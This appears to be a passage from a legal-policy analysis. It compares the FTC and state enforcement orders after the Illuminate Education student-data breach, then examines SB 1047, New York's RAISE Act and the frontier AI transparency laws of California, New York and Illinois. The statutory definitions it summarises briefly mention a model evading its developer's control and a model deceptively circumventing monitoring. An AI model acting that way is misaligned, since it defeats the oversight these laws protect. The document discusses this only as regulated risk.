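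The intruder used them to create a new account that bypassed multifactor authentication, then copied 787 database backups. The backups held unencrypted information on more than 10.1 million students, including names, birth dates, disabilities and disciplinary incidents. Illuminate did not notice until January 8, 2022, when several of its websites went down. It agreed to pay a ransom for the return of the data, but did not get all of it back and could not confirm that the intruder had kept no copies.

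The enforcers' accounts differ on how Illuminate missed the intrusion. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the state's findings and the settlement terms, an Amazon monitoring tool flagged 44 unusual events between December 27 and January 2, but Illuminate had not looked at them. The California Attorney General added that the tool could not send alerts by itself and that Illuminate had not installed one that could. The FTC, however, alleged that the intruder worked for 13 days without triggering the company's detection system. New York's account is more specific and arguably more damaging, since Illuminate only had to read the warnings it already had.

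The FTC and the New York Attorney General also differ in how they describe an outside contractor's reports. The FTC alleged that the contractor had given Illuminate's security a "C" in January 2020 and found a year later that the company still had not fixed weak account controls and passwords. The New York Attorney General described the same reports but specified that these findings concerned an internal server, not the cloud systems that the intruder entered. The warning is therefore weaker evidence than the FTC's complaint suggests, but it still counts against Illuminate because the contractor had found many accounts that appeared inactive, and the intruder got in through an old account.

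Illuminate never learned how the intruder had obtained the keys, and it was slow to identify whose data had been taken. It first told New York schools that the breach affected about 1.1 million current and former students, then raised the figure to 1.7 million after a new analysis in 2023. The FTC counted nearly 387,000 students whom the company first identified in October 2023. That number is hard to reconcile with New York's, but by either count some families waited almost two years for a warning that the company's own procedures called for within 72 hours of determining that a breach had occurred.

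### What each enforcer objected to

The FTC and all three states faulted Illuminate for not watching for suspicious activity, and the FTC, California and New York also faulted it for controlling accounts poorly. California alleged only one other failure, that the company kept backups in the same part of its network as the live databases. The FTC and New York didn't mention the backups, but they criticized Illuminate for leaving data unencrypted, fixing known flaws slowly and keeping records it no longer needed. As an example of unneeded records, the FTC cited a former New York client's student records, which dated from about 2011 to 2013.

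A security manager who read only California's complaint would therefore have a different list of failures from one who read only the FTC's. All the allegations seem fair on these facts, but the differences show how much discretion an enforcer has in choosing which failures to allege. Later companies will look to those failures for guidance.

In its complaint, California called closing old accounts "basic security" and separating backups "common sense." It did not mention the twenty controls, though they include account monitoring. The FTC quoted contracts in which Illuminate promised Colorado school districts practices no less rigorous than the "SANS Top 20 Security Controls," an earlier name for the same list. So this private standard, which California's attorney general had endorsed as a minimum, mattered here mainly because Illuminate had promised its customers to follow it.

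### What each enforcer had to prove

The FTC could rely only on Section 5. According to its summary in the Federal Register (2025), it brought one count of unfair security practices and two of deception, over Illuminate's promises of reasonable security and timely notice after a breach. The unfairness count required substantial injury. The FTC alleged that students had suffered or were likely to suffer fraud, identity theft and lost time, and that disclosing a disability or special-education status could hurt them when they applied for jobs or college. It did not describe an actual case of any of these harms. If Illuminate had contested the case, a court might have had to decide the questions about likely and intangible harm that the LabMD litigation left open.

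California had an easier route because its student-privacy law, known as KOPIPA, and its general data-security law both directly require reasonable security. The state's unfair competition law treats a violation of another statute as unfair competition, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The attorney general could therefore seek penalties for unreasonable security without showing that any student had lost something. He also sued under the false advertising law and, because Illuminate stored details of students' medical conditions, under a medical privacy law meant mainly for health care providers.

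New York relied on an education law and its regulations, which combine a general standard with specific rules. Contractors must maintain "reasonable" safeguards and encrypt student data. Whether Illuminate had encrypted the data was a yes-or-no question. The state also invoked its ban on deceptive practices and a statute against repeated illegal acts. It did not invoke the SHIELD Act, probably because that law protects data such as Social Security numbers and bank details, which do not appear in New York's description of the stolen data.

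Connecticut's student-privacy law requires security that meets or exceeds industry standards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action Under Connecticut's Student Data Privacy Law* (2025). The state can therefore use the security profession's standards to judge whether security is adequate.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) describes the settlement as the first enforcement of both the California and the Connecticut student-privacy laws, and the second major action under New York's. Connecticut enacted its law in 2016, so software companies serving its schools went nine years without a public case showing how the attorney general interpreted the duty. A new, generally worded law may stay undefined for a long time if nobody enforces it, and the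 first case may then define it in reaction to one company's mistakes.

### The orders side by side

The FTC proposed its order in December 2025, revised it after taking public comments, and issued the final version on June 5, 2026, more than four years after the breach. The FTC reported a 2–0 vote. The privacy group EPIC (2026) had asked for stricter limits on how much data Illuminate could hold, and credited the agency with adopting many of its recommendations. Under the final order, the company must delete student data it doesn't need and also stop collecting it, unless its customers ask otherwise.

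The table compares the FTC's *Decision and Order* with the California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* and New York's assurance.

| | FTC | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Commission consent order | Court judgment by agreement | Signed assurance, no lawsuit |
| Payment | None | $3.25 million | $1.7 million |
| Removing access for departed staff | Within 30 days | Within 24 hours | "Promptly" |
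| Multifactor authentication | For all staff and contractors who reach stored student data; must resist phishing | For remote access, or "reasonably equivalent technology" | Not listed by name |
| Encryption | Product databases, both stored and in transit | "As reasonable and appropriate" | Student data, by a method suited to its sensitivity |
| Fixing serious flaws | "Timely" | No deadline | Within 30 days |
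| Penetration tests | Yearly | Yearly, from inside and outside | Not listed by name |
| Backups | No separate rule | In a different network segment from the originals | No separate rule |
| Old data | Delete unneeded data within 90 days; publish a retention schedule | Remind schools to review what they store | Offer schools contracts that provide for deletion |
| Outside assessments | One early on, then every two years for ten years | One early on, then yearly for five years | One within a year, then yearly for three years |
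| Duration | Ten years | Seven years for the specific controls | Seven years for the program and controls |

According to Connecticut's attorney general, the state's terms include data inventories, penetration tests, a right to delete data, vendor monitoring and a review of the company's contracts with Connecticut schools.

Although the orders differ, each requires Illuminate to put a qualified person in charge, assess its risks, adopt safeguards to match, test them and adjust. The FTC's early settlements used the same sequence, and New York's version follows it almost clause by clause. The attorneys general had their own statutes and could have written different terms, but they apparently found the federal template good enough to build on, and added to it.

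### Whether the states were more prescriptive

In *FTC's Proposed Consent Order With Illuminate Education*, a law-firm article written soon after the FTC's announcement, Marashlian (2025) contrasted a "light-touch" federal remedy with detailed state mandates. He advised companies to measure themselves against the states' standards because the FTC's order was written in general terms.

Marashlian was right about the money, but the final federal order does not support the rest. It requires vulnerability scans every four months, a login method that does not rely on text messages, file-integrity monitoring and many other controls. He compared the FTC's assessments every two years unfavorably with Connecticut's yearly penetration testing, but the FTC's order also requires yearly penetration tests. His description fits the agency's summary in the Federal Register, which covers the entire security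 program in one sentence. The FTC could have added the detail after he wrote, but EPIC described the revisions as changes to the limits on data, so most of the technical controls were probably there from the start. The FTC had rewritten its orders after LabMD, so controls like these are to be expected.

The breach happened because Illuminate failed to cut off a former employee's access. California now requires the company to cut off departing employees within a day, while the FTC allows a month. But the FTC demands more than California does on multifactor authentication and encryption.

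California's judgment also has a lot of the wording that troubled Judge Tjoflat. Illuminate must "consider and adopt where reasonably feasible" the principles of zero-trust architecture, a design in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. A violation of that requirement would be hard to prove. The seven-year limit applies only to the specific controls, while the general duty to keep an "appropriate" security program, which a judge would find hardest to enforce, has no end date.

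The orders also differ on who may approve a substitute for a required measure. The FTC will accept another form of login only if the Commission approves it in writing. California allows "reasonably equivalent" technology for many controls, which leaves a court to settle any dispute. New York lets Illuminate's own security chief approve certain alternatives for managing access keys, if that person documents why they are widely adopted and at least as secure. New York also requires the company to follow Amazon's published best practices for access keys where feasible. Amazon can revise those practices at any time, so this part of the order can stay current without action by the attorney general. The FTC had similarly tied Wyndham's order to the payment card industry's standard.

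The FTC's and California's orders require roughly the same number of assessments, but California's come in half the time. California receives every report, whereas the FTC and New York receive the first automatically and must ask for the rest. The FTC has the most control over the assessor, whom it can reject at its sole discretion. It also requires Illuminate to prepare a redacted, publishable copy of each later assessment. California treats the reports as confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so other companies won't learn from them what satisfied the attorney general.

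### The money

The three states collected $5.1 million in total. The FTC collected nothing, as expected in a first case under Section 5. According to its December announcement, it can now seek up to $51,744 for each violation of its order.

The payments to the states followed no obvious common formula. New York received $1 per affected student, and Connecticut, where the breach affected 28,610 students, received a little over $5. California's rate is unclear because the joint announcement gives two figures for the number of affected Californians. Connecticut's attorney general put it at 3 million, which works out to about $1.08 per student, while California's attorney general, quoted in the same document, put it at more than 434,000, which works out to about $7.49.

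These sums are small compared with what California could have sought. If a court had counted even 434,000 students as one violation each, a single statute would have allowed penalties of more than $1 billion. A court was unlikely to award that much against a company of this kind, and judges have discretion over how to count violations. But the possibility gives an attorney general bargaining power that the FTC lacks in an ordinary first case, and it helps explain why a company would agree both to pay and to accept detailed terms.

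### How far the case generalizes

The three states announced their settlements together and thanked one another for cooperating, but each applied its own law and wrote its own terms. Illuminate must satisfy all of them and will probably run one program built from the strictest version of each duty. The FTC made this a little easier by accepting assessments that the company also uses for other regulators, as long as they cover everything in the federal order. Even using the higher count for California, more than half of the 10.1 million students lived outside the three states, so most of the families involved had to depend on the FTC's order for protection.

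No judge tested the claims against Illuminate. California's settlement needed court approval, and *$3.25 Million Settlement, Injunctive Relief Approved In Student Data Breach Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a judge granted the state's unopposed request. The parties had agreed to the judgment without evidence or a trial. In New York, Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the findings, and promised not to deny them publicly except in legal proceedings. The state actions therefore resemble most FTC cases, whose claims are also untested, even though California's ended in a judgment.

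Illuminate may also have had unusually little reason to resist. Renaissance Learning, another education company, bought it three months after the breach. Before the settlement, Illuminate told New York that it had encrypted all student data, disabled inactive keys and moved its security under its parent's program. New York's assurance repeatedly orders measures "to the extent it has not already done so." Detailed terms add little work for a company that has already done most of what they require. A developer that thought a demand was technically wrong, or that it would slow down its products, might bargain much harder.

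This was also an easy case on its facts. A forgotten administrator account, unread warnings and unencrypted children's records would fail almost any standard of reasonable security, and Massachusetts had required companies to block former employees' access since 2010. The case is little evidence of how attorneys general would treat a company that had made a defensible choice between two precautions.

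Marriott's settlements offer a second case for comparison. In October 2024 the hotel company settled with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia over a long intrusion into its Starwood guest database, and with the FTC over that and other breaches. As with Illuminate, the states received money, in this case $52 million, and the FTC received none, as the difference in their penalty powers would predict. But the states and the FTC had coordinated closely, and both required a broad security program with outside assessments every two years for twenty years. The differences in technical terms between Illuminate's orders therefore look more like the result of separate negotiations, and they could easily shrink when enforcers draft together.

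## Two general safety duties that never took effect

Before California and New York adopted their current frontier AI laws, each state's legislature passed a bill with a much broader duty. Both bills would have required large developers to guard against unreasonable risks of catastrophe and left the attorney general and the courts to decide what that meant. The FTC had handled data security in much the same way, without a statute written for the purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it.

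### Reasonable care in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power, along with some expensive modified versions. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

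Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against one. A separate clause barred release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

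The bill did not define reasonable care, but it listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised it:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

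None of the four factors was conclusive. All concerned how the developer went about its work, and none covered the cost of a precaution or the model's possible benefits. Section 5(n) requires the FTC to weigh such benefits, and a California court could probably have considered them too, under the ordinary meaning of reasonable care. The list also applied only to the duty of care, so it would have given a judge little help in deciding when the risk of releasing a model was unreasonable.

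The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. This would have avoided some of the trouble in the LabMD case, where the judges had nothing specific to compare the company's conduct with. But if the attorney general alleged that the protocol itself omitted a necessary safeguard, the case would again have depended on competing experts.

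Earlier drafts gave more guidance on the standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes a version that would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. By June 2024, the bill called for the division to advise the attorney general on possible violations and provided for model jury instructions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

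The final bill dropped the division but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out, state guidance was not mandatory. Developers only had to "consider" it, along with industry best practices and guidance from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would therefore have been mostly up to the attorney general and the courts to define reasonable care, as had happened with the FTC.

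### When California could have acted

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, but collect civil penalties from a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation, or $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

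The bill set no such condition for injunctions. If a developer was about to release a model without adequate safeguards, the attorney general could apparently have asked a judge to block the release before anyone was hurt. This seems to have been a late change, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said the June version's remedies were available only after harm or in response to an imminent threat.

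Until some harm or imminent threat arose, California's attorney general could have obtained an order but no penalty, which is roughly the FTC's position in a first data-security case. A developer that released a model without writing any protocol would have broken the law immediately but might never have owed a civil penalty.

SB 1047 would have given the attorney general better information than the FTC usually had, since the FTC often learned of weak security after a breach. The bill would have required a developer to have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance every year, hire an outside auditor annually from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have read the full protocol and audit report on request, and might have found a serious gap before it led to harm.

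In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The committee reports that he stressed the "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of regulating a risk before there is good evidence about it.

### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its general duty had two provisions. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm." It also could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk.

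The act did not define "appropriate" or "unreasonable", and it had no list of factors like California's. The safeguards clause also did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, the clause required adequate safeguards, not just a careful effort to choose them. A court would probably still have asked what a sensible developer would have done, because it is hard to judge whether a risk is unreasonable in any other way.

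Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of the kinds California listed or from a model's own criminal conduct. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it. The person's conduct also had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent it through different design, security or safety protocols. These tests are familiar from negligence and product-liability cases. A developer would have had much to dispute under them if, say, a terrorist had used its model in a way no one had anticipated.

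The bill was more specific when introduced. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453* contained the same safeguards clause, but also required a yearly outside audit and a protocol detailed enough for a third party to check compliance. Legislators dropped both requirements before passing the bill and replaced penalties based on training costs with fixed maximums.

| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, as passed |
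|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Reasonable care" to implement appropriate ones | Appropriate ones, to prevent unreasonable risk |
| Release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Barred | Barred |
| Factors for judging the developer | Four, none conclusive | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the model's training compute cost | $10 million |
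| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $30 million |
| Condition for a penalty | Actual harm or an imminent threat | None beyond the violation |
| Injunction before any harm | Apparently available | Available |

For a model at California's $100 million threshold, the two states' maximum penalties would have been the same. California's maximum would have grown with the cost of the model, but New York could have imposed its penalties before anything went wrong. The FTC generally cannot do this in a first case under Section 5.

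### How New York replaced the duty

New York governors sometimes sign a bill only after legislators agree to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Hochul has used this process actively, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025). Her opening proposal for the RAISE Act was a complete rewrite. City & State (2025) described it as nearly identical to SB 53, the narrower law that California had enacted after the veto.

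Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but wrote in her approval memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She said she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications", including published safety frameworks with standardized criteria and a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

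The complaint about specificity was fair, but it could apply to several parts of the bill. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, made a similar point about incident reporting. Developers had to report certain events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, and he noted that even a very small increase might count. Legislators could have fixed that problem without changing the safeguards duty.

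The changes that followed also went beyond "clarifications." The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that contained neither the general safeguards duty nor the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that those obligations were "fundamentally different" from requirements to describe risks. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which did not make the law clearer. Berman and Oberfield report that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively. Uncertainty about the standard and the amount of liability were probably both real concerns.

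The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the result, saying in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) that largely matching California's law would create "clearer expectations" for companies working in several states. That is a reason to prefer one standard across states, but the shared standard could as easily be a general duty as a disclosure law.

The only trace of the original approach is in the amended act's findings, where legislators wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might use that sentence to interpret an unclear provision, but the attorney general could not sue a developer simply for failing to take due care.

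The original text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the repealing amendment until March 27. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the original act as in force from March 19. A developer that deployed a model during those eight days was arguably subject to the safeguards duty.

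The gap had little practical effect. Atleson had said earlier that he did not think anyone in the state government was treating the March date as real, and Borgia expected most companies not to work hard to comply with a text that was likely to change. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

### Vagueness

The most obvious objection to both duties is that a developer could not tell in advance what the duties required. Companies had made the same objection to the FTC's data-security standard. It failed as a defense to liability in Wyndham's case but succeeded as a challenge to the FTC's order in LabMD's.

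A frontier developer might have had a stronger fair-notice argument than Wyndham did. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most expensive models, which might have been severe enough for a court to require clearer warning. Wyndham's alleged lapses were also very basic, whereas a developer that had tested its model at length and released it with several layers of protection could more plausibly say it had no idea a court would call the remaining risk unreasonable.

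A state could have avoided LabMD's objection more easily. Its attorney general could have asked a judge to order particular measures, such as testing before each release whether the model helps with biological weapons, instead of "appropriate safeguards". The FTC made the same change after it lost. Specific measures would have made the order less vague, but until the attorney general sued, the developer would still have had to guess what the law required.

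### The lack of settled practice

Even by the time of the FTC's early data-security cases, security professionals had already worked out much of what "reasonable" security meant. A company accused of poor security would therefore have had a weak argument that there was no accepted practice to follow.

It is stronger for frontier AI. The New York State Legislature found in its 2026 amendment that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed consistent and sufficient information. Developers thus broadly agreed that they should have a framework, but not on which safeguards a given model needs or how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. A court would have had to answer those two questions under either bill.

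SB 1047 tried to address this by comparing each developer's protocol with its competitors'. But only a handful of companies train models of this size, so the comparison would have rested on very few examples. If they all neglected the same danger, each could have defended itself by pointing to the others. The bill made the comparison relevant but not conclusive, so a court could still have found every protocol in the industry inadequate. That was a sensible way to keep companies from lowering their standards together, but it also meant that a company couldn't be sure matching its rivals was enough.

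Newsom's concern about evidence bears on the same problem, because judging whether a precaution was reasonable requires some idea of how well it works and how likely the harm was. Data-security enforcers could learn from frequent breaches. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so most of the evidence would have had to come from developers' tests and reports of smaller incidents.

### Hindsight

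After a disaster, the missing precaution tends to look obvious, and critics complained that the FTC, too, judged companies in hindsight. The commissioners in LabMD held that the agency should judge risk as of the time of the conduct, but few cases reached a decision on the merits, so courts hardly tested whether it did.

Hindsight would have been a serious concern under SB 1047, since a developer would normally have faced penalties only after harm or during an emergency. A jury that had just heard about hundreds of deaths would find it hard to imagine how small the risk had looked before release. The original RAISE Act would have reduced that problem by letting New York seek penalties earlier, but without an incident, the attorney general would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable from tests and expert predictions alone. The FTC struggled with a similar task in its unfairness claim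 against D-Link.

As a partial remedy, both bills required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A careful developer could have used those records to show what it knew and why it thought its safeguards were adequate. The same records would have been damaging to a developer that saw a warning and released the model anyway.

### The case for a general duty

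The best argument for such a duty is the one the FTC's defenders made, that negligence law already relies on a flexible standard of reasonable care. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both expressly left other laws in place, so a developer could have faced a negligence claim with or without these bills. Their main effect would have been to let a public official enforce a similar standard, sometimes before anyone was injured. Private plaintiffs generally have to wait for an injury, which is a poor way to deal with the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

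As with the FTC, the comparison is limited because neither bill would have come with a body of court decisions about frontier AI. If developers had settled as readily as companies did with the FTC, courts might not have developed one.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a more practical argument for SB 1047 in June 2024. It said the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and what developers already claimed to do. It called basic assessments, along with a ban on using models in extreme cases of unreasonable risk, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. This argument is more persuasive about the burden of paperwork than about liability, since a company may willingly run safety tests and still object to a court deciding whether they were good enough.

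Detailed rules also go out of date, as the FTC's expectation of regular password changes did, and AI safeguards are likely to change faster than password policies did. SB 1047 would have directed a state agency to update even the definition of a covered model, by revising its computing-power threshold every year from 2027. A statute that prescribed particular filters or tests would have needed at least as much revision, whereas a duty to use appropriate safeguards could have stayed unchanged while the safeguards improved.

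Legislators could have combined the two approaches, as New York had done for data security in the SHIELD Act. A revised RAISE Act could have kept its general duty and added examples like testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring for misuse and protecting the model from theft. That would have addressed much of Hochul's complaint, although a developer that did everything on the list could still have been unsure whether it had done enough.

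## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow it, but leave out the general safety duty. California acted first, when Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a year after his veto. New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of it. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

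The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A frontier developer is a company that trains one, and a *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting its affiliates. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

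- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws create a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as everywhere else. That is probably true of the paperwork the laws require. But three attorneys general will apply the shared wording separately, and in the Illuminate case, enforcers with the same facts objected to different things.

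### What the attorneys general can enforce

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
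| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Yes | No general power |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

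Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists only the registration statement under Illinois's 2027 date. But the statute delays only the framework and the audit, so transparency reports and incident reports also appear to be due from 2027. For the first year, developers will apparently have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require.

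In all three states, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a "compliant document" that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Illinois adds a penalty for failing to get the yearly audit.

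A critical safety incident can be unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs) or a loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. It can also be harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. Even without injury, an incident occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

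The list of violations does not include having unreasonable safeguards. The penalties are also modest. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to one. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the laws do not explain how to count violations. If a developer skips a promised test for ten models, an attorney general could presumably argue that it committed ten violations.

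Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clauses do not apply to them. The clauses also do not mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wanted a judge to order a particular safeguard would probably have to rely on another statute, such as the unfair competition law that California used against Illuminate or New York's law on repeated illegal acts. All three AI laws leave such remedies in place. In a first data-security case, by contrast, the FTC can get an order but usually no penalty.

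The attorneys general will learn of problems in different ways. The Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly, while New York's relies on the financial services office, which must consider passing them on. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California and Illinois protect employees who manage these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general. These employees may be the best source of evidence that a company's practice differs from its published framework.

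### A compulsory promise

A frontier AI framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations.

The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins call this "a self-described policy commitment", not a mandate. A developer could address the topic by writing that it will consult outsiders where useful, which would commit it to almost nothing.

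An attorney general's easiest case would resemble the FTC's encryption claim against Guess. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test. The attorney general would have to prove only that the developer made the promise and skipped the test. An unfairness case would require proving injury and weighing costs and benefits, and a deception case would require showing that the promise mattered to customers.

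The AI laws require a large developer to publish a framework, so it cannot avoid this kind of case by promising nothing, as BJ's could. But the laws let each developer decide how much to promise in the framework.

Vague wording may protect a developer less than its lawyers hope. The FTC treated Lilly's general statements about privacy as a promise to take steps "appropriate under the circumstances". If a developer commits to "appropriate" mitigations, an attorney general can ask a court to decide whether they were appropriate. The developer's own wording would then restore much of the duty that New York repealed. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer precise but modest promises, such as running a named test before release without saying what score would stop the release. Such a promise would be easy for an attorney general to enforce but would do little to make the model safer.

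### The terms left open

The phrase closest to a safety standard is "adequacy of mitigations", but it appears only in the list of topics the framework must cover. The framework must describe how the developer reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, so at first each developer decides what counts as adequate. An attorney general can sue if the developer skipped its review or released a model that failed its own criteria. Suing over criteria that were too lenient would be much harder.

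The New York State Legislature authorized the AI office in the state's financial services department to adopt regulations that implement the act, and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably require developers to disclose the evidence they used to judge their mitigations adequate. A rule that set a minimum level of safety would be more open to challenge, because legislators had removed a duty of that kind from the act.

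Developers must also describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Frontier developers have agreed on few such practices so far. Attorneys general could look for consensus by comparing the developers' frameworks, which are all public. If four developers test for a danger and a fifth never mentions it, the fifth may have trouble explaining how it incorporates best practices. But the duty is to describe an approach, so the developer could answer that it considered the test and rejected it. Standards bodies could define the phrase more precisely without any state acting.

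A "compliant document" is one that meets the law's requirements, but that definition doesn't settle how much detail is enough. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York's attorney general therefore has a better argument against a framework that lacks detail, and the state's financial services office could set the required level of detail by rule before anyone sues. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An attorney general could argue that a heavily redacted framework is not compliant.

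This may be the easiest open term to enforce early, because a state lawyer can start by reading the framework without waiting for an incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the choice of how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices, to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements resembles the FTC's ban on deception, except that the AI laws do not specify whose choices a statement must affect. Few people pick a chatbot for its protections against biological weapons, but business customers, investors and state officials may care about them. The ban also covers more than official documents and advertisements, so an executive's answer to a reporter could apparently violate it. Courts will have to settle these points if attorneys general bring cases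 under the ban, and the FTC's deception cases are an obvious source of guidance.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincere belief is therefore not enough if the developer ignored test results that contradicted the statement. Section 5 contains no such exception. The exception brings a reasonableness standard into these laws, but applies it to what the developer said, not to how well it protected the public. A judge would probably ask what the developer knew at the time, which makes internal test records and employees' warnings important evidence.

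The exception does not cover breaches of the framework. A developer that missed a promised test but sincerely and reasonably believed it had run them all would have a defense to the charge of making a false statement. It would still have failed to follow its framework, though a court might set a low penalty because the violation was not severe.

### The Illinois audit

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

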